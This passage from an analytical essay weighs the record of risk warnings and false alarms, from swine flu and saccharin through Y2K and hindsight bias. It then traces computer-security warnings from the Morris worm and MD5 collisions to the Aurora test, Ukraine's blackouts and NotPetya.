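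Some preacher may have said so, but there seems to be no record of a scientist or engineer who did. The recorded fears were narrower. Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the jolting and speed of trains injured the brain and drove passengers mad. Newspapers reported on "railway madness", and some by-laws required insane passengers to travel in a separate carriage. In 1889 a New York lineman, John Feeks, died in the cables above a street after touching a telegraph wire that should have carried only a low voltage. New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their wires. Meanwhile, Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned to persuade the public that his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current was deadly.

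The alarm over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is a better example of an end-of-the-world warning. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the collider, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already explained why this was wrong. One reason was that cosmic rays with more energy than the collider can produce have been striking the Earth for billions of years without destroying it.

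Warnings about AI hacking mostly concern hospitals, banks and power companies, so they are more like the warnings about railway madness and overhead wires than predictions of the end of the world. Railway madness was a false alarm, though it had some medical support, but overhead wires were killing people.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner began the most thorough count of false alarms in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction. Most came from a handful of books and reports, including an earlier edition of the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the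 Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). The council says its purpose is to separate proven risks, such as cigarettes, from scares based on "questionable, hypothetical, or even nonexistent" evidence.

For each case, the researchers looked first for a verdict from an international body such as the World Health Organization, then for a national one, and reviewed the journals themselves if they found neither. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if officials had taken measures against the risk and there was "high confidence" that the risk was absent. Hansen and Tickner kept these two conditions in their later chapter for the European Environment Agency. Bans, restrictions and compulsory labels qualified as measures, but a decision to do more research did not. If expert panels disagreed, the researchers usually did not call the case a false positive.

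Hansen and Tickner list their verdict on every case, and the totals are:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

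"Too narrow a definition of risk" means critics had dismissed one danger and overlooked another. In a risk-risk trade-off, reducing one danger increases a different one. For instance, nitrites in bacon can form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but they also prevent botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture told producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, inspectors found the compounds in hardly any bacon.

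Swine flu was the most expensive of the four false positives. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died after a forced march. Their virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions. At the time, scientists believed a new strain of flu always led to a major epidemic, and some thought dangerous strains came back every sixty or seventy years. In March, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. He later said that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution".

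About 40 million Americans had the injection before the government suspended the programme in December. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six deaths. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

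Hansen and Tickner think it was virtually impossible to know in advance that the danger wasn't real. That seems a little generous to the American programme, because its scientists knew that British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers in 1976 and that only four fell ill, all with minor symptoms. Still, six volunteers is a small sample, and the last comparable virus had been catastrophic.

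The other three cases also began with evidence. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats does not seem to apply to people. In 1968 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. It approved no new uses of irradiation until the 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found irradiated food safe. After southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, ruined much of the American maize harvest in 1970, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize the next year. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

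### How far to trust the count

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a reply in the same journal, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox called the counting exercise an excellent idea but rejected the way Hansen and colleagues had carried it out. Cox argued that they had labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. For example, they had treated a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value, and a statistical association as a proven cause. In a dioxin case, they had counted the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence of a real danger. Such criteria would classify some imaginary risks as real, which could explain why the study found so few false alarms.

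Hansen and colleagues published a response, and in the later chapter Hansen and Tickner concede that reading scientific literature involves some subjectivity, so other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently. They published their criteria and verdicts so that anyone could repeat the classification. They remain confident that genuine false positives are few. They also suggest that some of the mistaken claims that a warning was a false alarm came from industries that recruit experts to cast doubt on any risk linked to their products.

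The list of cases gives each side some support. Hansen and Tickner have good reason to distrust the critics whose books supplied the cases, because those critics counted ozone depletion, global warming, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as false alarms. But Hansen and Tickner also class the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe.

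The total depends even more on the undecided cases. The four confirmed false positives are less than 5 per cent of the 88. If all 32 undecided dangers turned out to be imaginary, the share of false alarms would be 41 per cent. Adding the 11 unregulated alarms, which can be false even though no regulator acted on them, would raise the share to 53 per cent. The true figure must be lower, because those 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

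The 88 cases cannot produce a base rate for warnings, however they are sorted. They were on the list because somebody had already called them false alarms, so it left out most of the warnings that everyone accepts were right, as well as those that everyone has forgotten. For the same reason, the study cannot support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers, which would require a sample of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out.

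The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to such a sample, according to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He took 31 alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had catalogued because they had caused public controversy. With another generation of evidence, he judged 18 of them valid and 13 not. That makes 58 per cent valid, but the figure covers only warnings that became controversies and leaves out an unknown number that never reached a newspaper.

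A proper base rate requires somebody to record every warning when it is issued and check it afterwards. The US National Weather Service does this for tornadoes, but no comparable register exists for warnings about technology. In 2003, only about one in four of the service's tornado warnings was followed by a confirmed tornado, according to *False alarms and close calls*. The paper argues that the official figure poorly measures both the number of real false alarms and the forecasters' skill.

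The tornado records also offer evidence on whether false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. *False alarms and close calls* questions the common belief that they do. But *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that, other things being equal, tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a higher share of warnings are false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent. If people respond to warnings about technology in the same way, a false alarm is partly responsible for the harm when the next warning proves true.

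### Hindsight

Anyone who reads an old warning today knows what happened next, which makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. The classic evidence comes from three experiments that Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes how students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage did not reveal who won, and the students used it to estimate the chance of each of four outcomes.

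Students who had read only the passage put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent on average. Those who read it with an added sentence saying that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. A third group was told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won. Their average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among students who were told no outcome. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four different stories, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In every one, people thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of about 11 percentage points.

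The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. An old memo may similarly seem more important after a disaster. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear".

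In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They overestimated what they would have known. In the third, people overestimated what others had known. Telling historians to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent the same error.

Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists one successful replication and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.6 standard deviations. Across many studies of different kinds, the average effect is small, with a correlation of about 0.17. Depending on the task, hindsight bias would change the decisions of at most 7 to 27 per cent of people.

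Even a modest hindsight bias matters here, because almost everyone who writes about a dismissed warning knows the outcome. A reader who knows that Challenger broke apart will probably overrate how clear the engineers' case was the night before. Hindsight can also make false alarms look more foolish than they were. President Ford's vaccination programme would have a different reputation if the flu had come back. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) adds that people who forget how often the past surprised them may be overconfident about the future.

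### The Year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers often stored a year as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. A program calculating the age of someone born that year would get 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999, but 00 − 65 = −65 in 2000. Engineers had known about the fault for decades, and during the 1990s companies and governments began correcting it. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion. A centre backed by the United Nations tracked each country's progress. Russian officers joined American officers in Colorado over the New Year so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for a missile attack.

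The public had heard that the Y2K bug might make planes fall from the sky and power grids fail. On 1 January 2000 there were scattered faults but no catastrophe, and many people concluded that the warning had been a false alarm. This annoyed many programmers, who had spent years working to prevent failures. The New Year would have been quiet whether the repairs had worked or had never been needed, so the lack of a catastrophe could not by itself show which was true.

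The programmers could point to a fault that anyone could reproduce by setting a computer's clock forward, and to places where somebody had missed it. After the New Year, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The staff did not discover the mistake for several months.

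The sceptics' best evidence came from countries and organisations that had done little to prepare. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less on repairs than the United States or Britain, but they also had few serious problems. Many small businesses and American schools had also left their systems largely unrepaired. Some failures should have appeared before 2000, because many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999 and many programs dealt with future dates, but few serious ones did.

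Those comparisons are not entirely fair, because countries that spent less generally relied less on computers. Many of them used software that American companies had already corrected, and those that started late could copy methods that others had paid to develop. A small shop could also wait for its till to fail before fixing it, but an air traffic control centre could not. Sceptics can use the same argument, though, because large organisations also had plenty of unimportant systems that they could have left until something broke.

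The Year 2000 problem was probably partly a prevented harm and partly a false alarm. Payroll, pension and banking programs did arithmetic with dates, and leaving them unrepaired would have caused real damage. The predictions of falling planes and widespread blackouts were probably false alarms, given how little happened in countries that had prepared badly. It is much harder to say how much of the money was wasted. Finding out would have required leaving a random selection of comparable systems unrepaired and counting the failures.

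### Telling good warnings from bad

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R.P. Eddy, a former diplomat, propose a way to recognise true warnings in advance. They call a person who gives one a Cassandra, after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their "Cassandra Coefficient" has two dozen criteria covering the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. A warning deserves more attention if, for example, it comes from a proven technical expert who relies on data and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm. It also deserves more attention if people are rejecting it because the predicted harm has never happened before, or because nobody is clearly in charge of dealing with it.

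Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, by a professional investor, tests the criteria on Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud. Several financial experts had suspected Madoff for years. The reviewer scored the person who raised the alarm high but the warning itself and its critics low, and concluded that the criteria would have made this true warning a fairly low priority. The reviewer could only reach "maybe" on several other warnings, including one about dihydrogen monoxide, an old joke that lists the dangers of water under its chemical name.

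The same review raises the base-rate problem. Clarke and Eddy praise an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008. The reviewer replies that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning that something is wrong with some company, and that the accurate warnings look too much like the mistaken ones. Clarke and Eddy say little about failed warnings, such as the predictions that population growth would increase famines from the 1970s onwards. Many cranks also feel personally responsible and think the experts are ignoring them. Without a comparison group of failed warnings, Clarke and Eddy cannot show that their criteria separate true warnings from false ones.

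Several of the criteria seem better at predicting whether officials will ignore a warning than whether it is true. They could still help an agency find its own blind spots. According to the review, Clarke and Eddy may mainly want a US government office for unusual warnings, which would be cheap enough to try but unlikely to make much difference.

Mazur used a better method, because the 31 alarms included some that proved false. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own rather than when the news was full of other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. The sample is small, though, and Resources for the Future points out an exception. Rachel Carson, whose *Silent Spring* (1962)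 warned about the pesticide DDT, was writing as a journalist and a citizen, soon after other well-known alarms, and was right about the damage to wildlife.

No set of criteria will catch every mistake, so it also makes sense to choose precautions that do less damage if the warning is wrong. In March 1976 one of the government's vaccine advisers suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. By some accounts, the officials in charge discussed this only during a break in the meeting, and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill. If the epidemic had come, many people might have died because of the delay. It never came, and storing the vaccine would have prevented the cases of nerve disease that the injections caused, while keeping the vaccine available.

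Hansen and Tickner recommend including a date for reconsideration in precautionary decisions and examining the alternatives carefully beforehand. They argue that the mistaken restrictions on food irradiation had little effect on consumers because food companies could also reduce contamination through better hygiene.

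## The record of warnings in computer security

Someone who warns about a flaw in a computer program can often prove it by building the attack and running it on a spare machine, whereas there is no quick way to prove that a chemical will harm people in thirty years. Computer security therefore has several well-documented cases in which a theoretical warning led to a demonstration and then to harm. It also has more than thirty years of forecasts of a sudden national catastrophe, which has not happened.

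### The Morris worm

Researchers had described most of the Morris worm's methods at least fifteen years before a student released it. Ware (1967), in *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, listed ways outsiders could steal information from a computer that many people shared over telephone lines. Ware was an engineer at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, and he then chaired a Pentagon committee on the problem. The government kept the committee's report classified for nine years, as Ware (2000) recalled in a note on *Security Controls for Computer Systems*.

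In 1972 James Anderson described a flaw now called a *buffer overflow* (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Buffer Overflows and History*, 2008). A program sets aside a fixed space in memory, the buffer, for what a user types. If it does not check the entry's length, one longer than the buffer spills into neighbouring memory. An intruder can choose the extra characters so that the computer runs them as instructions.

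The following year, an engineer named Bob Metcalfe wrote *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (1973) to fellow users of the ARPANET, the military-funded network that grew into the internet. He complained that people chose passwords such as their own first names, and that anybody with the right phone number could dial in without identifying themselves. Some of this had already been demonstrated. Intruders had recently crashed at least two of the network's main computers, and two Los Angeles high-school students had obtained a third computer's master password.

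Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm on 2 November 1988. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, describes its four ways of breaking into a machine:

- It overflowed a buffer in "finger", a program that answered questions about a computer's users.
- It used a testing option in the mail program sendmail, which let a sender address a message to a set of commands instead of a person.
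- It guessed passwords by scrambling dictionary words and comparing them with the scrambled passwords in a file that anyone could read. At some sites this broke more than half of them.
- It logged in to machines that trusted the one it was already on and so asked for no password.

Several people had already told the University of California, Berkeley, which distributed the affected version of the Unix operating system, that its software left the testing option switched on. According to *Sendmail Debug Mode*, part of an MIT analysis of the worm, the option was still on in Berkeley's next release and in Sun Microsystems' version. The scale of the attack surprised almost everyone, but the people responsible for the software knew about at least one of the flaws. In that respect, the case meets the third condition for a wrongly dismissed warning.

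The worm did its damage by filling machines with copies of itself until they stopped working, because one copy in seven never checked whether another was already running. It contained no instructions to destroy anything. Newspapers reported 6,000 infected computers. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, traces that number to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's machines, a percentage somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 infected computers more likely and estimated the total loss at between $100,000 and $10 million. The $100,000 figure must be too low, because two government laboratories alone reported combined losses of $172,500.

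Within about a month, the Pentagon's research agency had set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, now the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. GAO dates this to mid-November, while Spafford puts it after a separate break-in on 29 November, which prompted officials to cut the link between the military network and the ARPANET. The centre had a staff of five, about a hundred specialists on call, and no power to give orders.

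The worm changed emergency response much more than it changed software. More than a month later, several manufacturers had still not supplied patches for the flaws it used. One company explained that a single fix could require about a dozen patches, that a hasty patch might open new holes, and that sending one to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Fifteen years later, Spafford found that more than a quarter of newly reported security flaws were still buffer overflows.

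Some of the delay came from the network's basic design. Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* recounts that in January 1972 computer scientists debated whether messages should carry credentials identifying their sender. The internet was built without such credentials. Bommasani and colleagues argue that early choices like this one had locked in the network's weaknesses by the time it became commercial.

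### MD5 and the forged certificate

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991. It is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as the file's fingerprint. An MD5 fingerprint is 128 bits long, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible fingerprints. There are more possible files than that, so some files must share a fingerprint. Cryptographers call two such files a *collision*, and a hash function is safe for digital signatures only if nobody can find one.

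Somebody who tried files at random would need about 2⁶⁴ attempts to find a collision, far fewer than 2¹²⁸, because any matching pair will do. For the same reason, a class of 23 children has about an even chance of including two who share a birthday.

Collisions are dangerous because a digital signature covers only a document's fingerprint. If a contract to buy a bicycle has the same fingerprint as a contract to buy a house, a signature on the bicycle contract is also valid on the house contract.

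Cryptographers pointed out weaknesses in MD5's design in 1993, but nobody published a full collision until Xiaoyun Wang, Hongbo Yu and colleagues did so in 2004. Their method still had a practical limit, since both files had to begin identically and then differ in a few blocks of gibberish. In 2007 Marc Stevens, then a master's student, largely removed that limit. For any two beginnings, P and P′, Stevens could calculate filler, C and C′, that made the fingerprints match:

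MD5(P ‖ C) = MD5(P′ ‖ C′)

The symbol ‖ means that one piece directly follows another. MD5 processes a file in order and carries forward only a 128-bit running result. Once two files have the same running result, anyone can add the same ending to both and their fingerprints will still match.

Web browsers relied on these fingerprints. A browser confirms that a website is genuine by checking its *certificate*, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certification authority signs the certificate, and browsers accept the signature of any authority on their list. In *MD5 considered harmful today*, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues (2008) describe buying an ordinary website certificate from one of these authorities. They had prepared a second certificate that had the same MD5 fingerprint but named its holder as a certification authority. Because the fingerprints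 matched, they could copy the signature from the first certificate to the second. They could then have issued certificates that every common browser would have trusted for any website, including a bank's.

*MD5 considered harmful today* (Finney, 2008), a summary for a cryptography mailing list, reports that the calculation took 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. The team found six certificate authorities still using MD5. About 9,000 of the 30,000 certificates they had collected relied on it, and RapidSSL had issued 97 per cent of those.

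Microsoft's reaction was mixed. In *Information regarding MD5 collisions problem* (2008), Microsoft acknowledged that people had known of serious weaknesses in MD5 for years, and said it had banned MD5 from its new code. But in another post, Microsoft (2008) wrote that attacks on MD5 "were never considered to be very practical". In its formal advice to customers, Microsoft (2008) said the demonstration "does not increase risk to customers significantly", because the team had not published the mathematics needed to repeat it.

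RapidSSL's owner, Verisign, stopped signing RapidSSL certificates with MD5 almost immediately, but Microsoft overlooked one of its own services, which still used MD5 to sign software licensing certificates for businesses. In May 2012 researchers announced that they had found Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature, which let them disguise the program as an official Windows update. They had worked out a different version of the attack from the published one, so keeping the 2008 method secret had not protected anyone from them.

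Flame matches the earlier warnings closely but not perfectly, because the attackers needed a collision only for Windows Vista and later versions (Microsoft, 2012). On older versions, a separate mistake let them sign software with the licensing certificates without a collision. From February 2014, Microsoft used automatic updates to restrict MD5 certificates.

The 2008 team had also warned that SHA-1, a popular replacement for MD5, would probably fail before long. This time the industry acted sooner. Certification authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for public websites at the start of 2016, and Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting them in January 2017. Researchers published the first SHA-1 collision a month later. Forged website certificates based on SHA-1 are therefore a plausible example of prevented harm.

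### The Aurora test and Ukraine's power grid

In 1997 a US presidential commission warned that intruders might reach the electricity grid through the computers that controlled it. On 4 March 2007, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory tested whether an intruder could also break the machinery. In the test, called Aurora, they sent commands over a network to a 27-ton diesel generator and destroyed it.

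Every generator on a grid turns in step with the others. If a circuit breaker disconnects one for a fraction of a second, the generator has less to push against and speeds up. If the breaker closes again while the generator is out of step, the rest of the grid wrenches it back. The Idaho team reprogrammed a *protective relay*, a device meant to open the breaker when something goes wrong, so that it kept opening the breaker and closing it while the generator was out of step. Pieces flew off the generator, and then it began to smoke.

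The Aurora test changed practice slowly. The body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid sent utilities advice in 2007 and a fuller notice in 2010. The Department of Homeland Security restricted the technical details, which made it harder for utilities to judge the danger. Some power engineers argued that ordinary protective equipment would prevent the damage if set up properly. In 2014 the department mistakenly released more than 800 pages about the test to someone who had asked about an unrelated attack on Google, also called Aurora.

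On 23 December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had emailed infected attachments to staff months earlier and had stolen passwords. On the day, some operators watched their cursors move across the screen as the hackers opened the breakers. The hackers also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the blackout. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored the power within about six hours. In December 2016 a program now called Industroyer opened breakers automatically at a substation near Kyiv and blacked out part of the city for about an hour.

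The attacks showed that hackers could get at the grid, as the 1997 commission had warned. Unlike in the Aurora test, the hackers switched the power off without destroying any generators. Analysts at the security firm Dragos later concluded that the 2016 attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, probably to damage equipment when engineers restored the power, but had made a technical mistake. The closest match to Aurora is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that had wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing their speed.

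| Danger | Theoretical warning | Demonstrated capability | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak network security | 1972–73 | 1973, ARPANET break-ins | 1988, Morris worm |
| MD5 | 1993 | 2004, collisions; 2008, forged certificate | 2012, Flame found |
| Attacks on the grid | 1997 | 2007, Aurora test | 2015–16, Ukrainian blackouts |

In all three cases, 15 to 19 years passed between the warning and the harm. The time between the main demonstration and the harm varied much more, from about three and a half years for the forged certificate to 15 for the ARPANET break-ins. Flame's makers had forged their certificate by early 2010, so the actual gap after the December 2008 demonstration was little more than a year.

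These cases are well known because harm followed, so they have the same bias as the histories of leaded petrol and asbestos. Most security flaws never lead to a known attack. Researchers who compared lists of published vulnerabilities with records of attacks found evidence of attacks on roughly one in twenty. The true share must be higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but a company that ignores a flaw will usually suffer no harm from it.

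### "Completely theoretical"

In the 1990s, software companies often told people who reported flaws that the danger was theoretical. Sometimes this was fair, because nobody had yet written a working exploit. It was also convenient for the companies, which would otherwise have had to pay programmers to fix something no customer had complained about. In the Daily Herald's *In 1998, these hackers said the Internet would become a security disaster*, computer scientist Dan Wallach says that people spend money on real problems, "as opposed to hypothetical ones".

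The L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, responded by writing the exploits. Their website quoted Microsoft as saying "That vulnerability is completely theoretical", followed by the group's slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992". jericho.blog's *That Vulnerability is “Theoretical”!* investigated which flaw Microsoft had meant. One member remembered coining the slogan in about 1995 and backdating it to the group's founding. Another, known as Mudge, connected it with L0phtCrack, a password-cracking program the group released in 1997. These accounts conflict, and nobody has confirmed which flaw it was.

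L0phtCrack shows what the group meant by "practical". Windows accepted passwords of up to 14 characters but split them into two halves of seven before storing them. A 14-character password that uses only the 26 letters of the alphabet has 26¹⁴ possibilities, or about 65 billion billion. Cracking each half separately takes at most 2 × 26⁷ guesses, or about 16 billion, which is four billion times fewer. L0phtCrack let anyone with a copy of the stored passwords do this. The group sold it to system administrators, and the GAO was a customer.

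Seven of the hackers testified before a US Senate committee in May 1998. They said that software companies had no reason to care about security because failures cost them nothing, and that the government had neither the skill nor the will to do anything about it. Mudge added that any of the seven could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, said, "We're going to have to do something about it." According to the Daily Herald, officials then failed to act forcefully.

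The 30-minute claim referred to the system networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. Networks mostly accepted these announcements without checking them. The weakness was real, and in February 2008 a Pakistani telephone company trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally cut it off in much of the world for about two hours. Nobody has taken down the whole internet this way.

The hackers' complaint about software companies proved much more accurate. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU program spread through Microsoft's email software by sending itself to everyone in each victim's address book. The Daily Herald reports that it infected an estimated 10 per cent of the world's computers and cost more than $20 billion, although such estimates are rough. More outbreaks followed, and large customers told Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, to improve security or lose their business. In January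 2002 Gates made security the company's highest priority. Thousands of engineers stopped work on new products to change how Microsoft built software, but the results took years to reach customers.

The L0pht's demonstrations had more effect on how companies handle reports of flaws. The group found that emails to Microsoft's security address went unanswered, while a public alert on its own website got the attention of journalists and then of the company. Criminals could also read the alerts, so a compromise emerged in which researchers give a company a fixed time to fix a flaw before they publish it. This is still common practice.

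### Electronic Pearl Harbor

While the hackers were warning about particular products, others were warning that the whole country was at risk. In 1991 the writer Winn Schwartau told Congress to expect an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 1993 the RAND analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt published the article "Cyberwar Is Coming!". Richard Clarke, who later co-wrote *Warnings*, spoke of a "digital Pearl Harbor" at a Microsoft conference in December 2000, and Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, used a similar phrase in 2012. No known cyberattack has killed anywhere near as many people as the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which killed about 2,400 Americans.

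In the 1990s RAND also turned the idea into a series of games in which officials had to respond to an imaginary disaster. It named them after *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans had watched. In one game, which RAND published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. Lawson points out that in the real war between the United States and Iran in 2026, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective part of Iran's response.

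Lawson, who studies how Americans talk about cybersecurity, calls such scenarios a kind of fiction that people mistake for evidence. An agency or a company imagines a catastrophe, journalists report that serious people are worried, and those people's worry gives everyone else a reason to worry. The organisation that wrote the scenario often benefits from the policy the scenario is meant to encourage, as when a security company makes a film about a disaster and sells protection against it. Lawson thinks the AI companies' recent "day after" exercises repeat this pattern. In earlier work he drew on research into blackouts and wartime bombing, which found that people in disasters mostly help one another and rarely panic, contrary to what many scenarios assume.

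Lawson mainly argues that these fears distorted policy. RUSI similarly argues that exaggerated threats compete with real ones for money and attention, and that governments wrongly treated cyberattacks as something to deter, like nuclear war. It quotes James Lewis, a researcher at an American think tank, who called cyber catastrophe "entirely imaginary" and a poor basis for policy.

That distortion is plausible, but neither Lawson nor RUSI measures it. Doing so would require estimating what governments would have spent on ordinary security without the talk of Pearl Harbor, and they might have spent less. Frightening stories can also have good effects. Lawson notes that President Reagan's diary credited *The Day After* with helping to change his views on nuclear war. RUSI is also suspicious of words such as "could" and "may" in warnings about AI, but every theoretical warning needs such words,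 including the accurate ones about MD5.

Some of the exercises were also partly real. Lawson's list of fictions includes Eligible Receiver, a 1997 Pentagon exercise in which a National Security Agency team used publicly available tools to break into real military computers. The team only simulated the exercise's attacks on power grids and emergency telephone lines, but an official who heard that Eligible Receiver had "succeeded" could easily have believed that the team had shown it could black out American cities.

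### NotPetya

The most expensive cyberattack of the 2010s began in Ukraine on 27 June 2017. Hackers working for Russian military intelligence had broken into the company that made a popular Ukrainian accounting program and used its update system to deliver malware now called NotPetya. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but even victims who paid had no reliable way to get their files back.

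NotPetya spread in two ways. It used an exploit stolen from the National Security Agency and published online that April, and it collected passwords from the memory of infected machines to log in to others. A single unpatched computer could therefore let it into a network in which every other machine was up to date. Microsoft had issued a patch for the vulnerability in March, and in May another program, WannaCry, had used the same vulnerability to disrupt hospitals across England. Six weeks later, many organisations still had not installed the patch, much as some had not installed available fixes in 1988.

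The program damaged banks, hospitals, airports and government offices in Ukraine, where a minister estimated that it had wiped a tenth of the country's computers. It also reached multinational companies with offices there. Maersk, the Danish shipping line, had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers and lost up to $300 million. The White House put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

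The attack did real harm on a large scale. It also resembled the forecasts in that a government carried it out, it came without warning and it disrupted essential services. But the $10 billion in damage was only about 0.012 per cent of the world's output that year, and Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas two months later, did about $125 billion of damage. Ukraine was the main target and the worst affected country, yet its government and economy kept working. Since 2022, Russian missiles and drones have caused far longer and wider blackouts there than Russian hackers have.

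NotPetya therefore supports a milder version of the forecasts, in which states and criminals repeatedly do serious damage that societies can repair. Deaths do occur. In 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that delays caused by an attack on its blood-testing supplier had contributed to a patient's death. Much of the financial harm comes from a steady stream of smaller crimes. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that weak internet security costs American consumers between 0.9 and 4.1 per cent of GDP each year. Even the lower figure would be more than twenty times the damage from NotPetya, but the range is so wide that the estimate should be treated as a guess. The Pearl Harbor comparison drew attention to a single terrible day and so described this kind of harm poorly.

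### A flaw in a product and the collapse of a society

In testimony to senators, the L0pht warned that software was badly made and that the internet could go down in half an hour. Only the warning about software came true. Both warnings came from the same experts, so the senators could not have used credentials, which Clarke and Eddy's criteria emphasise, to decide which one to believe.

Other people can check a warning about a particular flaw. Anyone with enough computing power could look for an MD5 collision, and trying the forged certificate in a browser showed whether it worked. Nobody can test a forecast of social collapse in this way. The Aurora test destroyed one generator, but it could not show how many generators an enemy could reach at once, how quickly utilities would replace them or how people would cope in the meantime.

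Collapse also requires several conditions to be met at once. Suppose a month-long national blackout would require attackers to break into enough power companies, destroy equipment instead of just switching it off, prevent repairs, and want to do this despite the risk of war. If each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers broke in and had the motive, but they did not destroy the heavy equipment or stop engineers from restoring power by hand.

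The best reply to this argument is that the steps may not be independent, because so many organisations use the same software. Spafford credits the variety of operating systems in 1988 with limiting the Morris worm to at most a tenth of the internet, and he warned in 2003 that machines had become much more alike. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a few hours, grounding flights and delaying operations. This was an accident rather than an attack, and most organisations recovered within days, but it showed that one mistake in one product can stop hospitals, airlines and banks at the same time.

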